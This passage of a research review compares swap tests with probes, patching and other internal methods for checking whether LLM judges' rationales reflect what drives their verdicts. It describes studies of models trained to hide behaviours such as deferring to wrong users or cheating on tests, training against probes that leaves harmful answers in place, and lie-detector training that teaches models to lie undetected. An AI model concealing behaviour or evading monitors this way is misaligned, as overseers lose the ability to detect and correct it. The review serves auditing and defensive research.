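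The edit was not perfectly selective. Gemma-3-12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic setting, which seems more than was needed to close gaps of this size. Its MMLU score fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

The study does not fill in the two-by-two table, because the researchers found silent reasoning in closed models but edited the activations of open-weight ones. An exploratory analysis came closer to combining the two kinds of evidence. When the models reasoned before deciding, features related to demographics showed up more clearly when the researchers traced influence back from a layer about 70% of the way through the model than from the final output. This could mean that the models use demographic information internally but suppress it in what they write. Karvonen and Marks draw no strong conclusion, because they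 examined few models and could have analysed the data in many ways.

Asking a model to reason can also change how much a cue affects its verdict. With one company's description in the prompt, three closed models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The bias disappeared when they reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. A rationale is therefore not reliable evidence of the decision the model would have made without it.

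### Whether leaving out a cue is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving a hint out of an explanation doesn't prove the explanation unfaithful. They say a model's computation is spread over many components, so any short text about it has to leave things out. An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. Their measurements support part of this argument, because they show that the written reasoning affects the answer and isn't just added afterwards.

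They also found that models sometimes name the hint if they get more attempts. For each question, they sampled many responses that followed the hint and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that followed the hint and $c$ is the number that named it. With the professor hint, the value reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the other two hints, it barely rose for any of the three models. The researchers take the increase as a sign that a single response is incomplete. They argue that chance mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint.

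Different base rates alone can explain why the curve rises for one hint and stays flat for another, so the measure is less informative than it looks. If a model names the hint in 10% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If it names the hint in 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. Someone who reads a judge's rationale also sees only one response, while the measure counts a mention in any of 16. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, their other tests gave similar results when they kept only responses that contained none of the hint's words.

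The dispute is partly about definitions. If a faithful rationale must name the factors that determined the verdict, a rationale that omits a decisive label is unfaithful about that label, however the label affected the verdict. Brevity also justifies omissions less well for a judge than for a model describing a long calculation. A rationale needn't list every small influence, but a label that reverses the verdict is a large one, and the prompt may have told the judge to ignore it.

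Mirtaheri and Belkin's results also suggest a practical reply. At the end of the reasoning, the activations held information about whether the hint had mattered, and GPT-5-nano could not recover that information from the text. Even if the hint acted entirely through the wording, a reader would still not learn that the hint was the cause. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a rationale played no part in the verdict if it omits a cue.

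Naming a factor also does not show that it affected the verdict. Xu had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 claims labeled "conflicting", and for 18 of them it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 23 of 33. Both judges described the opposing evidence accurately.

### Asking a second model to check the reasons

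Another language model might be able to tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one by reading it, even if people cannot. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this on explanations of decisions by rule systems, such as the eligibility rules for public housing. The rules are explicit, so a program can compute exactly which facts caused a denial. Twenty models explained the denials, and three of them then acted as judges and rated a sample of 2,800 explanations.

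When the prompt asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges' ratings barely distinguished explanations that cited a true reason from those that did not (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings, but a high pass rate was expected because most explanations did cite a true reason.

A different question in the same prompt worked much better. It asked whether changing exactly the facts that the explanation named would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna's ratings separated explanations that passed this test from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.97. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so the method depends on a strong model.

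These explanations concern a rule system's decision, not the explaining model's own verdict, and the second model could reason from the facts of the case. A language model judge has no written rules from which a second model could work out the effect of changing the prompt. Still, the result suggests that when checking a rationale, it is better to ask whether the verdict would change if the named feature changed than whether the stated reason is true. "Answer A is more detailed" can be true of both answers in turn, as in the business-etiquette example, or true of A without influencing the verdict.

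The same study shows why even this question can mislead. One family was ineligible for public housing both because its assets exceeded the limit and because it owned a suitable home. The explanation correctly named the assets but omitted the home, and reducing the assets alone would not have changed the decision. Likewise, if a "new" label and a first position would each be enough to make a judge choose answer A, changing only the label leaves the verdict as it was. The two-by-two table would record the label as not driving the verdict. To catch such cases, a researcher has to change the cues together as well as one at a time.

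## Internal checks and swap tests compared

A researcher who suspects that a cue drives a judge's verdicts can swap the cue and rerun the judge, or look for the cue's effect in the judge's activations. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Cues it can reach | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test | A second run, and ideally a repeat of the first; no weights or labelled data | That the judge used the cue, but not which activations carried it | Order, names, source labels and other cues that a researcher can exchange cleanly | Misses a cue if another cue is enough to produce the same verdict |
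| Probe | Weights and labelled examples; after training, one run per verdict | Decodability | Any property with labels, including style | Detects something that merely accompanies the property, or stops working on new data |
| Patching | Weights and a second, matched prompt | Causal influence; also use, if a small patch undoes the change that a real cue caused | Mostly cues that a researcher can exchange without changing the number of tokens | Misses a component's role if a parallel pathway carries the same information |
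| Ablation | Weights, and a component or direction to remove | Causal influence | Cues for which a researcher has found a direction or a set of heads | Other components compensate, or the edit creates activations that never occur in normal use |

### What patching adds to a swap

A swap test measures a cue's whole effect on the verdict. When Xu and colleagues added a note that an answer had been carefully revised, Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by an average of 1.15 points on difficult science questions and 0.41 points on school mathematics. This measurement doesn't require activations, so they could also make it on closed judges such as GPT-4.1.

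Patching can reproduce this total effect but can't improve on it. Suppose two prompts differ in a single token, which is "new" in one and "old" in the other. A researcher runs the "old" prompt but replaces the vector that enters the first layer at that token with the one from the "new" prompt. That vector was the only difference between the runs, so everything the judge computes from then on is the same as in the "new" run. Therefore $M_{\text{patched}} = M_{\text{clean}}$, and the normalised patching effect is exactly 1 for any judge whose verdict responds to the label at all. Copying the label's activations at every later layer as well gives the same result, so both versions repeat the swap test with more computation.

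Patching becomes informative when it covers only part of the computation. Suppose the logit difference in favour of answer A is 1.2 with "new" and −0.3 with "old", a total effect of 1.5. If the researcher copies the label's activations from the "new" run into the "old" run only from layer 10 on, and the difference rises to 0.6, the patch restores 60% of the effect. The missing 40% reflects information that had already passed from the label to other tokens in earlier layers. The shares restored by different patches need not sum to 100%, because several pathways can carry the same information.

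If the label comes before the answer, the researcher can also copy only the activations at the answer's tokens. A small effect would suggest that the label acts later, when the judge compares the answers. A large effect would be consistent with the judge assessing the "new" answer differently, although those tokens might just hold a copy of the label. A swap test alone can't provide this evidence about how the label affects the verdict, but the researcher still has to perform the swap because each patch uses activations from both versions of the prompt.

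### What swap tests can't provide

A probe needs only one judgment to estimate the risk that the verdict will flip, but this may save less computation than it seems. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the researchers replayed each saved run to record its activations. The replay takes extra computation, which a developer can avoid by recording the activations during the original run.

Internal methods can also study cues that nobody can swap cleanly, such as a judge's own style. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that only a model's own computation can show what its output relies on. In their example, an outside observer can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether a screening model's score depends on it. That is true if the observer has only one résumé and one score, but someone who can change the name and run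 the screener again can measure the dependence from outside, as Karvonen and Marks did. The argument is therefore more persuasive for style than for names or labels.

Even for style, a researcher needs good examples to find the right direction in the activations. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures that always showed water birds over water and land birds over land. They found the direction for the background by placing 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations, which amounts to a swap. Changing only the style of an answer is much harder than changing only the background of a picture.

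Once they had the direction $v$, they could use it to repair the model. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\nabla s(z) \cdot v\right)^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the activation vector, $s$ is the model's score for a class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how much the score would change if the activation moved slightly along the background direction. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 51.6% in its worst group, where each group combines one kind of bird with one background. With this penalty and several variants of it, worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7%. For a judge, $s$ could be the logit difference between the answers and $v$ the direction for length. Fel and colleagues used a similar method in preference training for language models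 of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They penalised the dependence of the models' preferences on sycophancy, which reduced sycophancy without changing the training data.

Knowing where a bias arises is less useful when a simple remedy exists. Averaging a judge's logits over both orders of the answers cancels a general preference for one position, even if nobody knows which attention heads produce it. Biases toward a particular style or length can't be averaged out this way.

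### Why a probe is not an independent check

A probe trained on swap results can take less compute than the swap test, but its accuracy is still judged against swap results. If the probe in *Will the Judge Flip?* predicts a flip and the verdict stays the same, the study counts an error, even if swapping the order changed the probabilities substantially without changing the letter. Using the probabilities as labels would solve this problem, but collecting them would still require a swap test.

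*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the true explanation of a model's decision in practice. According to the paper, the common substitute of checking whether an explanation mentions a planted cue becomes less informative as models learn to resist such cues. This has partly happened with position bias. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates of 2% to 4% for two strong judges, and at those rates 1,000 pairs would contain only 20 to 40 flips for training or testing a probe.

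Attribution depends on interventions in the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and if training has prepared the model for the altered states these interventions create. The second condition favours swap tests, because a prompt with exchanged labels is ordinary text, whereas an ablation can create states that never occurred in training.

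To compare the methods fairly, researchers need models whose decisions have a known cause. They can create such a model by training it to follow a particular rule.

### Models trained to follow a known rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, and each model followed a random decision tree that used one to four of them. One group of models learned to state the true rule after the decision, a second learned to state a false rule based on entirely different fields, and a third received no training in explanations. For example, a model in the second group might base its decision on whether logging was off, but say it was based on tool access being enabled. The first two groups resemble a judge that gives its verdict first and then a rationale.

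A stronger language model then tried to predict a model's other decisions from ten of its decisions and the output of at most one other method. The table shows the accuracy of these predictions in percent. The last row is for a simple program, built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, that took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions.

| Information available | No training in explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
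|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| With the model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| With gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| With relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| With the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions, voting program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

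True explanations were the most useful information, but false ones did not help. Of the methods that use the model's internals, only gradients and relevance patching, a related form of attribution, clearly improved the predictions. They helped more with naming the fields in the rule. Without training in explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting the decisions also requires the exact thresholds, which these methods do not reveal.

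Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained only 2.3%, while the identity of the field explained 46.8%. The logit lens scores therefore mostly reflected what the input contained rather than what the model used. Probes of judges are hard to interpret for the same reason, because they can decode information that the model doesn't use.

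The benchmark didn't include swap tests, so its results don't show that internal methods beat them. The ten decisions came from random inputs, so the stronger model couldn't change one field while keeping the others fixed. Someone who could choose the inputs could run a starting case once, then use ten more runs to change each field in turn. The gains may not all come from internal access either, since the voting program used only the ten decisions and did about as well as relevance patching on the models with false explanations.

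### Searching for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is

Researchers can run a swap test only if they already have a possible cause to swap. In an audit, they may know only that something could be wrong with the model, so they have to find the cause first. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for this kind of search. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and was further trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

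With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools worked on inputs and outputs. They used another model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginnings of texts for the audited model to continue, and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

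Some internal tools did point to the cause. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator found this through conversation in only 1 of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools based on varied prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. For example, features about the format of programming problems appeared for a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator asked only general questions about code. A better investigator might therefore benefit more from internal tools than this one did.

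The audited model closest to a judge comes from an earlier audit, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. It did not act as a judge, but it held beliefs about judges. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), it had learned 52 false beliefs about the biases of reward models, for instance that they prefer recipes with chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense, and further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams discovered that the model was pursuing a hidden objective, but this count alone does not show which methods led to the discovery. *Diff Mining* later recovered several of the individual beliefs by looking for tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, among them "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin".

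In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped an auditor discover models' secrets in most settings, unlike in *Pando*. The kind of secret may explain the difference. If the secret is a single word, it can appear directly in a logit lens reading, whereas a rule about which field matters has no token of its own. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* also warns that training had biased one model's activations towards the secret, which made the internal methods unrealistically effective. A bias that a judge picks up in ordinary training may show up less clearly in its activations.

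None of these tests used a judge with a planted bias. An experiment could train a judge to favour answers with a cue such as a recent date, and to give other reasons in its rationales. Teams that didn't know the bias would then have the same number of runs to find it, some using only swap tests and others with access to the weights. Some of the judges should have two planted cues, either of which is enough to change the verdict, because swap tests that exchange one cue at a time would miss them.

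### Using the methods on new data

A swap test on new material requires new runs but no training. A probe applied to new material still relies on what it learned from its training examples. The evidence on how well probes transfer is mixed. Probes for position flips still ranked pairs usefully on a second benchmark, but Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes for the better answer mostly did no better than the judge's verdict on benchmarks they were not trained on.

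Even the flip probes transferred only partly to MT-Bench. A constant prediction equal to Llama-3.1-8B's actual flip rate there would have a Brier score of 0.155, and its probe scored 0.150. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.143 and 0.110. Llama's probe could still help to choose which pairs to check first, but its probabilities were hardly better than a constant. A developer who moves to new material still has to run the judge on a sample in both orders, as *Will the Judge Flip?* acknowledges.

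A probe that transferred between judges would reduce the need for labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe to read preferences on some judges and applied it to another judge without using any labels from that judge. On LLMBar, this raised agreement with people by 8 points and beat the new judge's own verdict in 78% of cases. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, agreement fell by 1 and 3 points. They also found that directions taken from one judge could shift another judge's score. Judges apparently share some internal structure, but not enough for a probe trained on some judges to work reliably on another.

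### Training a model on a probe's reading

When a probe detects a bias, a developer may want to train the judge until the probe no longer detects it. This may correct the judge's behaviour, or it may change only the activations the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows both outcomes. The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests and trained them using only a harmfulness probe and a penalty for drifting from the original model. When they kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. A similar method raised another model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

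A new probe still detected harmfulness after this training, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. The researchers measured this on texts from a dataset, so it shows that the models still distinguished harmful texts from harmless ones. It is weaker evidence that a probe would catch a model that had learned to misbehave in a new way. The models also did not always behave as a developer would want. They almost never refused openly, and many of their answers to harmful requests were garbled.

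A probe's reliability also depends on how its score is used in training. If gradients pass through the score, training can lower it by changing the activations for a given text, whereas using the score only as a reward mainly changes which texts the model writes. Fel and colleagues compared both methods in models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Passing gradients through the score suppressed the cheating but made the original probe much less reliable, although a newly fitted linear probe still worked. Across their experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when its score was used only as a reward.

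They also found that a linear probe can fail to detect a concept that the model still represents. In the image model, they used a method to remove the linear trace of the background at one layer. At that layer, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe scored 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. A developer who tested only the edited layer with a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the model no longer had the information.

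A judge may encode which answer came first as long as its verdict doesn't depend on the order. The penalty in the formula above allows this because it limits only how strongly the score responds to the direction. One variant multiplies that response by the amount of the concept in the activation, so training can reduce the penalty by erasing the concept. This happened in the bird experiment, where accuracy was high but the probe could no longer monitor the model.

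Another precaution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did this when training a model to make fewer false claims in long answers. The full system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model alone. The rest came from detecting doubtful claims and having the model retract or correct them. Training did not degrade the probes that supplied the reward, which worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's.

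A model can also learn to write texts that the probe misjudges, even when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a deception probe to help label training data, and undetected lies received more reward than the truth. When they tested for evasion, they ran the probe on the original model's activations, so a trained model could escape detection only through what it wrote. Some models became honest and others learned to lie undetected. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate probe, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, and a training method that let the model explore less.

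None of these studies trained a judge, but the same thing could happen to one. If a developer penalised a judge during training whenever a probe predicted a position flip, the probe might predict fewer flips while the verdicts flipped as often as before. Running the trained judge in both orders on held-out pairs would reveal this, because the swap test depends only on the verdicts.
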